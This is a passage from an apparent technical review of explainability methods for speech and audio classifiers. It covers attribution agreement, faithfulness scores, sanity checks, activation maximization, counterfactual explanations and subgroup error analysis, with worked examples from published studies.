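One second of speech gives 50 frames, so the top 20% is ten frames. If two models' top ten frames have six in common, their agreement is 0.6. Randomly shuffled scores would give about 0.2.

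Across the 36 pairs of the nine models, median agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of task, method and type of input. Integrated gradients generally did best. It reached about 0.7 for gender when Shen and colleagues applied it to the output of the encoder's first layers, but agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME, which silenced 10-millisecond pieces of audio, was barely above the shuffled baseline in most cases. The researchers suggest that neighbouring pieces this short carry much the same information, so silencing one has a tiny, noisy effect.

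Averaging the fine scores within each word did not help, and agreement on the commands stayed below 0.6. Silencing whole words gave much higher agreement, although it was lower for the location than for the action and the object. In a five-word command the top 20% is a single word, so high agreement means that two models depended on the same word, but it does not show which sounds in the word mattered. For gender and speaker identity, no combination of method and input was consistently reliable, even with whole words.

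### Do equally accurate models use the same cues?

Low agreement is evidence against an attribution method only if the nine models use the same cues. Shen and colleagues assume this because the models started from the same pretrained network, were almost perfectly accurate and gave nearly identical outputs. Accuracy is weak support for this assumption, since Models A and B in the invented example were equally accurate but used different cues.

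The agreement between outputs is not much stronger. Shen and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. For the gender classifiers it was 0.999 over the whole test set, but models that are right on nearly every clip must agree on nearly every clip, whatever cues they use. On the clips that at least one model got wrong, kappa was only 0.356 for the gender classifiers and between 0.52 and 0.68 for the other tasks.

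Some of that drop comes from how the researchers selected the clips. Suppose that exactly one of the nine gender classifiers fails on each clip, and that the two answers are equally common overall. Then 28 of the 36 pairs agree, or 78%, compared with 50% by chance, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.78 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.56$$

The observed 0.356 is lower, so the models' disagreement on difficult clips went beyond one stray error per clip. The figure is imprecise, because with 99.9% accuracy on about 2,400 test clips, the nine models made only about 20 errors in total. Still, the assumption that the models share cues has the least support on the clips an engineer most wants to explain.

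For commands, attributions for the same nine models agreed well when Shen and colleagues silenced whole words, so the models probably depended on the same words. The attributions agreed much less when the researchers averaged fine-grained scores over those words, so much of the disagreement on commands must come from the attribution methods.

There is no such check for gender, because pitch is audible in every vowel. One model could rely mostly on the first vowel and another on the last, and a valid method would give them different explanations. A single model could also use all the vowels about equally, and then tiny differences would decide which frames made the top 20%.

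An engineer can partly separate these causes by repeating the explanation on one model. Running LIME twice on the same model and clip shows how much of the variation comes from its random choice of which parts to silence. Gradient saliency gives the same scores every time for the same model and clip, so any difference between models trained with different seeds comes from their gradients.

### Checking explanations against marked sounds

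To test whether an attribution is valid, researchers need to know which part of the recording should matter. In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) used TIMIT, a collection in which linguists marked the start and end of every speech sound. They took one sentence read by all 630 speakers and ran a program that transcribes each recording as a sequence of sounds. For each sound in the output, they used LIME to rank the segments of the recording and checked how high the segment containing that sound ranked.

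| Version of LIME | Correct segment ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silences the linguists' segments anywhere in the recording | 40% | 62% | 67% |
| Silences the linguists' segments within a short moving window | 49% | 76% | 83% |
| Silences equal 70-millisecond pieces within a moving window | 86% | 96% | 97% |

Random rankings put the correct segment in the top three only 6 to 12% of the time, so all three versions found real information. The last row overstates the advantage of equal pieces because nearly 40% of the sounds overlapped more than one piece, and Wu and colleagues counted a success if any of those pieces ranked highly enough.

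Wu and colleagues also used the explanations to examine why the program confused the vowel of "bird" with that of "boot". The highlighted segments differed between men and women, which led the researchers to notice that the error happened at two places in the sentence. The earlier place accounted for 64% of the women's errors and 47% of the men's. This finding is useful, but counting the errors at each position would have revealed it without LIME.

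Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, extended this kind of test to other sounds. Their models detected the word "little" in read speech, detected speech, music or dogs in AudioSet clips, and counted the kick drums in sequences of ten drum hits. The researchers knew when each event occurred and used those times as a stand-in for the correct explanation.

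They divided each clip into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 versions with 20 to 40% of the segments masked by silence or noise. As in LIME, they then fitted a simpler model to the classifier's scores. They compared three such models: a linear one similar to LIME, a form of SHAP, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a segment inside the event received a higher importance than a segment outside it.

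The random forest did best on every dataset, though for "little" all the methods had an AUC of almost 1. A linear model adds up a separate effect for each segment, so unlike a decision tree, it cannot represent a classifier that needs either "up" or "louder" but not both. However, the importance a random forest assigns to a segment has no sign, so it shows that masking the segment changed the score but not whether the score rose or fell. An engineer with a clip of "three" misclassified as "tree" would still have to silence the highlighted segment and see which way the logits moved.

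Event times are an imperfect reference because a drum hit fades quickly and its end may not affect the model's prediction. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second of each kick, the best method's AUC rose to nearly 1. The methods' ranking did not change, which suggests that the imprecise times did not distort the comparison on this dataset.

### Why faithfulness scores give a different ranking

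Most recordings have no event times, so researchers often use a faithfulness score. A common one measures how much the classifier's score falls when the highest-ranked segments are masked, similar to Pastor and colleagues' test of LIME. On the drum recordings, SHAP was the best method by this measure but the worst when judged against event times. Bolaños and colleagues masked between 1% and 50% of the segments, and the faithfulness scores did not follow the same pattern as the AUCs at any setting.

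A model can use parts of a recording that contain no evidence for the class. Suppose a classifier recognises calm speech by comparing the loudness of the voice with the hum in the pauses, which indicates the recording level. Silencing a pause then lowers the score for "calm", although the hum has no connection with the speaker's mood. Statisticians call an input like the hum a suppressor variable. Bolaños and colleagues consider it a weakness of faithfulness scores that an explanation can score higher by highlighting suppressors. For debugging, though, the pause is worth highlighting because the classifier uses it, even if checking the explanation against event times would count this as a mistake.

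The lack of a sign in random forest importances may also matter. If a segment that lowered the score gets a high importance, masking it raises the score and makes the explanation look unfaithful.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes several faithfulness scores that are not equivalent and can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the highest-ranked parts are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those parts are kept. In the earlier example, "turn it up, make it louder", an explanation that ranks "up" first gets the worst possible comprehensiveness for its top word, because removing "up" changes nothing while "louder" remains, but the best possible sufficiency, because "up" alone is enough to keep the output unchanged.

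Another version checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the clip and the baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP have this property by design, so passing is no evidence that either method found the right parts of the clip. Ranjan and colleagues plotted how quickly a speech recogniser recovered as they added the highest-ranked frames to a masked recording, and how quickly it failed as they removed those frames from a complete one. They treat the two curves as complementary evidence, not as proof that the frames caused the output.

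### The planted cough

Bolaños and colleagues also tested whether their best method could expose a shortcut. They took IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional speech, and added a cough at a random moment to every utterance labelled "happy". A model trained on the original recordings had an AUC of 0.761 for "happy". With the coughs, the AUC rose to 0.943, so the new model had learned to use them. The random forest located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. In the published example, the importance curve peaks at the cough.

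This is encouraging, but the test was easier than real debugging. The researchers knew the cough was there, so they could measure whether the method found it. A cough is also short, whereas steady background noise, the likely shortcut in the Pitt corpus, is present in every 100-millisecond segment, so ranking segments could not single it out.

In the same example, the cough also received some importance when the researchers explained the model trained on the original recordings, although that model had no reason to link coughs with happiness. Bolaños and colleagues think the model was reacting to an unfamiliar sound. An engineer who saw only this explanation might wrongly conclude that the training data contained a shortcut.

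The main benchmark included only clips that the model had classified correctly. This was reasonable because a model that misclassifies a clip may have used sounds outside the marked event, which would make the event times the wrong reference. The high AUCs therefore provide little evidence about how well the methods explain errors with unknown causes.

Someone also has to choose which clips to examine. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, point out that studies with planted faults usually show people only the affected examples. To illustrate the problem, they removed every negative film review containing the word "movie" from a training set, so that a model would associate the word with praise. Accuracy on test reviews containing "movie" fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing, which confirmed that the model had learned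 the false cue. But fewer than 3.3% of reviews contained the word, so someone who read explanations for 20 random reviews would have less than an even chance of seeing it at all.

### Sanity checks from image recognition

Researchers in computer vision had raised similar doubts earlier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should change if someone destroys what the network learned. They replaced the network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second check, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared the heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

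Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both checks, but guided backpropagation failed. This method is a version of gradient saliency that discards negative values on the way back through the layers. Its maps hardly changed when random values replaced the model's parameters, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects and needs no training.

With integrated gradients, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after several layers of the network had become random, even though the correlation with the original scores, counting their signs, had dropped to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the input, so the shape of the input shows through even when the gradient is meaningless. The same should happen with a spectrogram. The bright stripes of a vowel could stand out even in a heatmap of an untrained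 network, so a heatmap that looks like speech is not evidence that the method works.

Whether a method fails the check can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation also passed, because its maps highlighted the right object for a trained network but not for a random one. The paper accepts the principle behind the checks but concludes that they give no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation. An engineer can run the check on any speech classifier by randomising its parameters and explaining the same clips again. Passing shows that the explanation depends on the model, but the explanation may still be wrong.

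### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and other colleagues tested whether heatmaps could reveal particular faults. They trained a network on pictures of birds in front of sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the background. They compared the heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background, scoring the similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

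The attribution methods did not help identify wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, then made attribution maps for each affected image from two models, one that had learned the wrong label and one that had learned the right one. The similarity between the two maps was at least 0.73 for every method, so a viewer would have little chance of spotting a mislabelled image from its map.

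In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when users, unlike the researchers in the background test, do not know where to look. In one experiment, a network estimated age from hand X-rays, and all the training images from one age group carried a hospital's tag. In other versions, the shortcut was a stripe pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag.

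When Adebayo and colleagues explained an image with the tag, the heatmap usually highlighted it. With gradient saliency, the similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65, but it was also 0.56 for a normal network that did not use the tag, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence of a shortcut. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Blur is much like steady noise in a recording because it affects a large area and has no distinct shape, but the researchers tested only images and do not claim that their results apply to other data.

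Images without the tag were even less helpful, because although the two networks' heatmaps differed, nothing in them pointed to a tag. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether a program could use differences that people overlook. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

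With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72 to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second set, it did about as well with images from an unrelated class that contained no shortcut. The heatmaps therefore contained information about the shortcut that a person would probably miss. However, the classifier had learned from networks with the same shortcut it later had to detect. An engineer who does not know the shortcut cannot train such networks, so the result only partly answers the doubts of Adebayo and colleagues.

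### Do people find faults more easily with explanations?

The listeners who judged L2I and L-MAC and the people who rated Pastor and colleagues' explanations did not have to find a fault in a model. Ranjan and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation of their method. Studies with images have tested fault-finding directly.

In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people saw a dog breed classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling it. With gradient saliency, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background-reliant model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

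The study with unknown shortcuts had 200 participants and used a similar scale. Participants who saw only a faulty model's outputs gave it a median rating of 4. When the researchers did not warn participants about possible shortcuts, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the median to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV, a method that tests whether the output depends on a concept the user chose in advance. It stayed at 3 for heatmaps.

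Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, obtained better results by giving people more information. Eighteen machine learning practitioners examined a bird classifier through an interface that combined heatmaps with lists of the features behind each class, a confusion matrix and a way to search for particular features. Two thirds of them identified faults, and the average was 3.5 faults, each with a suitable repair. All 18 used the interface, so the study does not measure how many faults they would have found without the explanations.

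Some participants also drew wrong conclusions. Several formed a theory from a few heatmaps and never checked it against more images. One decided early that the classifier relied too much on colour, looked for more examples and stopped searching for other faults. Others assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image must be the right feature.

That assumption was wrong for some of the planted faults. The classifier recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, and was usually right. Participants started from the errors in the confusion matrix and rarely thought to examine classes with high accuracy. Some found these faults by accident while investigating an error, but most considered them only after Balayn and colleagues prompted them.

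## What sounds does the classifier take as typical of a class?

Attribution explains the output for one recording, which someone has to choose first. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study mostly chose errors, and rarely looked at classes that the model got right for the wrong reason. Activation maximization doesn't need a recording. A program starts from random noise and changes it step by step until the classifier gives a chosen class a very high score. If the result for "angry" contains a hum, the engineer can suspect that the classifier relies on the hum, without first having to find a recording that shows the problem.

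### Turning noise into a class

Let $h_i(x)$ be the output of neuron $i$ for the input $x$, such as the logit for "three". The classifier's parameters stay fixed, and the program looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x h_i(x)$$

It gets there in small steps:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha\,\nabla_{x} h_i(x_n)$$

As in gradient saliency, the gradient measures how a little more energy in each cell of the spectrogram would change the logit. The step size is $\alpha$.

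The search usually reaches the target class, but the result usually sounds like noise. A one-second spectrogram with 98 columns and 128 frequency bands has 12,544 cells. If the gradient in each cell is only 0.01, up or down, changing every cell by 0.1 in the direction that helps raises the logit by about $12{,}544 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 12.5$. In the first section's example, a difference of 0.3 was enough to turn "three" into "tree". The changes don't have to form the stripes or bursts of speech. The classifier gives an output for any grid of numbers, but training only shaped its outputs for speech, and nearly all grids sound nothing like speech.

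Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, exploit the same weakness. Soomro and colleagues note that the added noise generally looks random and reveals little about the classifier.

### Searching the code of a decoder

Vision researchers first tried to keep the search among natural-looking images with hand-written rules, such as a penalty for large differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) instead used a decoder, a network that turns a list of numbers (the code) into an image. Two of the researchers had earlier trained the decoder to rebuild photographs from an image classifier's internal values and to make the results hard to tell from real photographs.

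The search changes only the code $y$, and the decoder $G$ draws the image:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \big(h_i(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\big)$$

The second term, with $\lambda = 0.005$, discourages extreme codes. Nguyen and colleagues also limited each number in the code to a range based on real photographs. Many of the resulting images look almost like photographs.

Collecting the real photographs that score highest would be simpler, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that a photograph of a lawn mower often contains grass, so a high score doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the grass. If a search that doesn't start from a photograph also produces grass, the neuron probably responds to it.

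The decoder might have added the grass, because it was trained on photographs too. To check this, the researchers trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary images and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered images had shuffled quarters in one network, swapped colours in another and blur in the third. With the same decoder, the search produced normal pictures for the ordinary classes and shuffled, miscoloured or blurred ones for the altered classes, so the decoder doesn't make everything look natural. It could still fill in a familiar background that has no effect on the neuron's activation, which this experiment did not test.

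The frames generated for a network that labels activities in video did not follow each other smoothly, which suggested that frame order didn't affect the network's output. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the frames of a real video, and the output barely changed.

The images were less useful for explaining confusions. Those for the classes with the lowest accuracy were as recognisable as any others, and those for two similar antelopes, impala and hartebeest, looked much the same. In preliminary tests, maximising the class's probability instead of its logit made the differences clearer. The same problem arises with "tree" and "three", because a search that raises the logit for "tree" can do so by strengthening the vowel that the words share. It would be better to maximise $z_{\text{tree}} - z_{\text{three}}$, the same difference that attribution methods should explain.

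### Speech commands from a classifier

Soomro and colleagues applied the method to speech in 2019, using the Speech Commands corpus and their CNN with 82.75% accuracy. To get the decoder, they trained an autoencoder on the same corpus. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses a spectrogram into a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the spectrogram from the code. They attached the decoder to the classifier's input.

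To hear the results, they used a ready-made vocoder, WaveNet, which is a network that turns mel-spectrograms into sound. They computed their own spectrograms with the code that came with it.

They ran the search with and without the decoder. One experiment started from random noise or random codes, and the other started from real test utterances and pushed them further towards their own class. They also trained a second classifier to the same specification to test whether the generated sounds would work on a network not used in the search.

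| | Classifier alone | With decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reached the target class | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Second classifier gave the target class | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words rated above 1.5 out of 5 for clarity | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average clarity of enhanced real utterances | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The first two rows come from 10,000 random starts per word. Guessing among 35 words would be right 2.9% of the time, so without the decoder the search exploited almost only features peculiar to one network's parameters. The spectrograms fit this explanation. The search on the classifier alone produced scattered dots, while the search with the decoder produced horizontal stripes like those of real speech.

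The 67.5% means that the sounds made with the decoder usually contained something that both networks had learned to link with the word, though not necessarily the word itself. Two classifiers with the same design and training would probably learn the same shortcuts, and a decoder trained on the same corpus could reproduce them. The second classifier also assigned many of the sounds generated for "up", "tree" and "go" to other words. Soomro and colleagues did not compare these words with the ones that the first classifier confused in real recordings, which could have helped find the causes of errors.

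In the listening test, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the clarity of each clip from 1 (completely unclear speech) to 5 (excellent). Each method generated three clips per word, and five people rated each clip. WaveNet limited the scores, since even unaltered recordings averaged only about 4 after passing through it. The decoder improved clarity for most words but not for the longer ones, "backward" and "forward".

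A score of 1.5 is easy to reach, since eight ratings of "poor" and seven of "bad" average 1.53. With the decoder, 12 of the 35 words still scored below 1.5. The listeners also saw the intended word before rating the clip, which makes the word easier to hear in unclear sound. Sturm's listeners, by contrast, had to name the genre of machine-chosen music themselves. Asking people to type the word they heard, as Warden did when checking the corpus, would have shown whether the generated sounds were recognisable.

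With real utterances, the ranking reversed and the version without the decoder got the higher rating, because encoding and decoding a recording smooths it and adds flaws. That version made only small, scattered changes to the recording, so the word stayed clear, but a listener could learn little from the changes about what had raised the score. Its higher rating is therefore not a reason to prefer it for debugging.

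### Did differences between speakers cause the errors?

Soomro and colleagues then used the method to investigate why their classifier got 17.25% of test utterances wrong. They ran the search on the codes of test utterances, pushing each one towards its correct label. They displayed the effect with t-SNE, a program that plots long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together.

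In a plot coloured by word, some mixed groups of dots separated into cleaner clusters, while many dots already in the right cluster hardly moved. In a plot coloured by speaker, utterances by the same person moved apart, and utterances of the same word moved in the same direction regardless of speaker. Soomro and colleagues took this as a strong indication that variation between speakers contributed greatly to the errors.

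The plots don't support that conclusion. The search raises the logit of the correct word, so it should bring utterances of the same word together and separate different words, whatever caused the errors. A clip misclassified because of fan noise would also move towards its word. To learn anything about speakers, the researchers needed a comparison, such as the same plot coloured by background noise or a measurement of how far correctly classified clips moved. They also didn't train a repaired classifier to see whether the errors would disappear. t-SNE is poorly suited to comparing directions because it distorts distances and angles to keep neighbours together.

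Counting each speaker's errors would be a better start, but the volunteers in this corpus recorded themselves on their own devices, so each voice comes with its own microphone and room. If a few people accounted for most of the errors, the cause could be their voices or their recording conditions.

A direct test would change only the voice. An engineer could take the misclassified clips and use a voice conversion program to give each one the voice of a speaker whose clips the classifier usually gets right. As a control, the engineer would also use the program to rebuild each clip in its original voice, since the processing alone might remove noise and correct some errors. If the new voices corrected 400 of 1,000 errors and the rebuilt originals corrected 350, the change of voice would account for a net gain of only 50. If the rebuilt originals corrected only 30, Soomro and colleagues would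 have been largely right. The engineer could also give correctly classified clips the voices of speakers with many errors, which should produce new errors if the voice is the cause. If the tests showed that it was, the next step would be to retrain with more speakers.

### Later doubts about generated examples

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) also raise doubts about this use of activation maximization. *Don't trust your eyes* examines the method on images, where researchers call the results feature visualizations. They first made networks produce misleading visualizations by adding a small circuit that could tell photographs from images made by the search, and that passed on the signal of a different class for the latter. The visualization for a unit that responded to feathers in photographs then showed a doughnut. Doing this for every class lowered the network's accuracy only from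 69.1% to 68.7%. Such tampering might concern an outside auditor, but an engineer debugging their own model has little reason to worry about it.

Their second experiment used an ordinary network. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. But in the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for photographs of a class were about as different from those for the class's visualization as from those for photographs of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third. The network therefore reached its high score for the visualization largely through different units from those it uses for photographs.

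Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing which inputs give the highest and lowest scores is not enough to predict the scores of other inputs, unless one already knows that the scoring function is very simple. This also applies to sound, where the same recording could get the highest "angry" score from two classifiers even if only one of them reacts to a faint hum in an ordinary clip. Errors occur in ordinary clips, often where two classes have similar scores, and the input with the highest possible score may be very unlike those clips.

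Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to get ideas, not to confirm them, and also looking at real examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites an experiment in which visualizations gave people no more insight into a network than real images did. For a speech classifier, it therefore makes sense to start by listening to the real clips that score highest for a class, which takes a few minutes. The similarity experiment used a search with hand-written rules, so a good decoder might do better. To find out, an engineer could compare the values inside the classifier for generated clips of "three", real clips of "three" and real clips of other words.

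### Diffusion models instead of decoders

Newer generators produce much clearer speech than Soomro and colleagues' autoencoder did. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. At every step it estimates a score $s(X_t)$, the direction in which the noisy spectrogram $X_t$ becomes more like real speech. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a classifier that has learned to work with noisy inputs:

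$$\tilde s(X_t, y) = s(X_t) + \gamma\,\nabla_{X_t} \log p(y \mid X_t)$$

The first term keeps the result natural, as the decoder does. The second resembles the step in activation maximization, except that it raises the log-probability of the class $y$ instead of its logit. A larger $\gamma$ gives the classifier more influence.

In *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation*, Makarov and Gerkmann (2026) built both terms around one classifier trained on the ten spoken digits in Speech Commands. They left the classifier's parameters unchanged and trained a small additional network to estimate the score from the classifier's internal values. A program that predicts listeners' ratings on a five-point scale gave the generated speech 3.10 without guidance and 3.26 with it.

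In another test, they trained the additional network on recordings of just one digit, while the classifier had learned all ten. As they increased $\gamma$, the generated digits became more like real ones, as measured by the values inside a separate network. The classifier had evidently learned enough about how the digits sound to guide a generator trained on only one of them.

Makarov and Gerkmann designed their method to generate speech, not to find faults in classifiers. It needs a classifier trained on inputs with every level of noise, and ordinary keyword spotters aren't trained that way. An engineer could retrain one this way, but the retrained classifier might use different cues from the one that made the errors.

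### The smallest change that flips the label

A typical "tree" may be of little help to someone with a particular clip of "three" that the model called "tree". It would be more useful to hear that clip with the smallest change that makes the model output "three". Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, which *Latent-CF* (2020) describes as the answer to the question of what minimal change to a sample would alter its classification. Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025), in *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, write the usual goal as a sum of three losses to minimise:

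$$L = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_\chi L_\chi$$

The first loss is small when the classifier outputs the desired class, the second when the changed input is close to the original, and the third when the changed input looks or sounds realistic.

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) shows what can happen in audio without the third loss. It tested eight public models that classify music by genre or singing by emotion. Their program removes different combinations of frequencies to find a small set that is enough for the model to give the original label. It then alters the strength or phase of the most important frequency in that set, followed by others one at a time, until the label changes. Altering one frequency out of about 240,000 changed the label 58% of the time, and altering five did so 78% of the time. A frequency in this analysis lasts for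 the whole clip, so listeners may well hear the change. But when Kelly and Chockler altered only short slices of the clip, changes that nobody could hear still flipped 62% of the labels.

They also combined several of the small sets of frequencies, and the models still gave the original label, although the result didn't sound like music. These experiments show how little the models need, but an engineer can't learn anything by listening to an inaudible change. *CounterFlow* (2026), which generates changed images, makes the same distinction between adversarial examples, which fool a classifier with imperceptible noise, and counterfactual examples, which show meaningful changes that can help a developer debug it. Kelly and Chockler's maps of important frequencies may be more useful for debugging. For hip hop, metal and pop, two of the models gave some importance to frequencies around 8,000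 Hz, which people don't usually consider musically informative. An engineer could filter these out and check how the accuracy changes.

For speech, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, generated changes that people can hear, using the voice conversion system StarGAN-VC to change the emotion in a clip while keeping the words and the speaker. In their online demonstration, *Relatable Explanations*, a user plays a clip that the system has labelled "happy", chooses another emotion and hears a version of the clip with that emotion. The page also lists the differences, such as higher pitch, greater loudness and fewer pauses, and highlights where they occur.

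A convincing conversion from one class to another may not show what the classifier relies on. *GANterfactual* (2022), a study of medical images, points out that a generator trained only to convert between classes learns how they differ in the data. The classifier may use only some of those differences. If the classifier relies on pitch alone, a converter that also changes loudness and pauses will give a misleading explanation. *GANterfactual* therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. With an existing converter, an engineer could change one property at a time and see which change flips the label.

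The conversion can also change features of the recording that should have stayed the same. *SEmoEdit* (2026) studies whether pretrained speech generators can edit the emotion of a recording. These generators learned words, speaker and emotion together, so changing one can affect the others. The paper measures the probability that an emotion classifier gives to the new emotion, the change in a speech recogniser's errors and the change in similarity to the original speaker. The same measurements would suit counterfactual speech. If the label flips and the words have become harder to recognise, the damage to the speech may have caused the flip.

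Other recent work has tried to make such searches more reliable, mostly with images. Searching a decoder's code is the simplest option, but *LeapFactual* (2025) describes two problems with it. In an ordinary generator, the same numbers in the code can affect both the class and everything else, so a change meant for one alters the other. The search also stalls if gradients fade as they pass back through the classifier or the generator. *Counter-DECEIVR* (Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras, 2026) avoids training a new generator for each classifier by steering an existing image generator with the gradients of a detector of fake images. It makes most of its changes in the areas that an attribution map marks as important. On two detectors and two collections of images, it outperformed earlier methods, including some that need training. If the attribution map is wrong, though, the edits will be in the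 wrong places.

Even a realistic change may flip the label on only one network. Sahatova and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, using a method that searches a decoder's code. The original classifier gave all the changed pictures the desired label. They then retrained the classifier ten times with different random seeds. On average, 19.5% of the pictures lost the desired label when the classifier only had to tell 1 from 8, and 4.6% did when it had more digits to choose from. An engineer fixing one particular model will want to know about the changes that work only on that model, but the changes that still work after retraining are a better guide to faults in the training data.

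## What do many errors have in common?

A property shared by many misclassified clips is more likely to point to a cause worth repairing than an explanation of a single error, which may apply only to that clip. The simplest way to find such a property is to compare error rates across subgroups, which are sets of test utterances that share a label such as speaker, noise level or speaking rate.

The excess error of a subgroup $S$ is its error rate minus the rate for the whole test set:

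$$\Delta(S) = e(S) - e$$

In a hypothetical test, a classifier misclassifies 100 of 2,000 clips, or 5%. Among the 80 clips with background noise, it misclassifies 20, or 25%, an excess error of 20 percentage points over the overall rate. If the errors were spread at random, about four would fall in the noisy clips, and 20 or more would fall there less than once in ten million tests.

Fixing a group of clips with a large excess error may still help little overall. The 1,920 quiet clips have an error rate of 4.2%. At that rate, the noisy clips would contain about three errors, so solving the noise problem completely would remove only about 17 of the 100 errors.

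### Searching combinations of labels

Suppose 30 of the 80 noisy clips also contain fast speech, and the classifier gets 15 of those wrong but only 5 of the other 50. Most of the errors on noisy clips then occur when people speak fast, which a comparison of noisy and quiet clips would miss. A program can look for such cases by trying every combination of labels. With 20 speakers, three noise levels and three speaking rates, there are $21 \times 4 \times 4 - 1 = 335$ subgroups if each subgroup can ignore one or two of these labels but not all three.

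Koudounas, Pastor and colleagues, in *Towards Comprehensive Subgroup Performance Analysis in Speech Models*, keep the search manageable with a program called DivExplorer. It skips subgroups below a minimum size, which they set at 3% of the test set. Adding a label can only make a subgroup smaller, so the program never has to examine narrower versions of a subgroup that is already too small. These are the worst subgroups it found for versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained on four collections:

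| Task | Worst subgroup | Result in subgroup | Result overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-assistant commands (Fluent Speech Commands) | Men aged 22 to 40, fast speech, no location in the command, high "total silence" | 60.5% accuracy | 91.7% accuracy |
| Assistant requests (SLURP) | Requests with the action "quirky" | 67.4% accuracy | 86.9% accuracy |
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | Happy speech with low activation, meaning a subdued voice | 44.7% accuracy | 74.7% accuracy |
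| Transcription (LibriSpeech) | Short, fast utterances by women, with few pauses | 17.3% of words wrong | 6.1% of words wrong |

The combinations are more informative than single labels. Accuracy was 64.0% on all happy speech but only 44.7% on happy speech in a subdued voice. Accuracy on sad speech in a subdued voice was 87.4%, so a subdued voice alone does not explain the errors. The model may have learned to associate happiness with a lively voice.

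The labels that describe a subgroup can be misleading. Koudounas and colleagues, for example, define "total silence" as the length of the utterance without its pauses. A label can also merely be correlated with the cause of the errors. Gender may be such a label in the worst subgroup for home-assistant commands, even though accuracy rose to about the overall average when the program replaced men with women. The collection has only 97 speakers, most of them in the training data, so one or two men whose speech the model often misclassifies could produce much of the gap. Counting errors by speaker would show whether they do.

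### False alarms

A search over many subgroups will usually find some that look bad by chance. If an engineer tests 500 subgroups at the 5% level and none has a true error rate different from the overall rate, about 25 will still appear to have a significantly higher or lower one.

The search on home-assistant commands covered 47,736 subgroups drawn from 3,793 utterances and took 1.3 seconds. Koudounas and colleagues called a gap significant if $t$, the gap divided by its standard error, was more than 2 in either direction. Chance alone produces a gap that large in about 4.6% of tests, so around 2,200 subgroups would have counted as significant even if none had a real gap. Many subgroups contain nearly the same clips, so false alarms tend to occur together, but their average number stays the same.

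The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 47,736 subgroups, $t$ would have to be about 4.9. The worst subgroup for commands had a $t$ of 7.05, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The worst for LibriSpeech had 4.16, just below the 4.3 needed with 2,414 subgroups. Even these calculations overstate the evidence if several clips come from the same speaker, because such clips tend to fail together.

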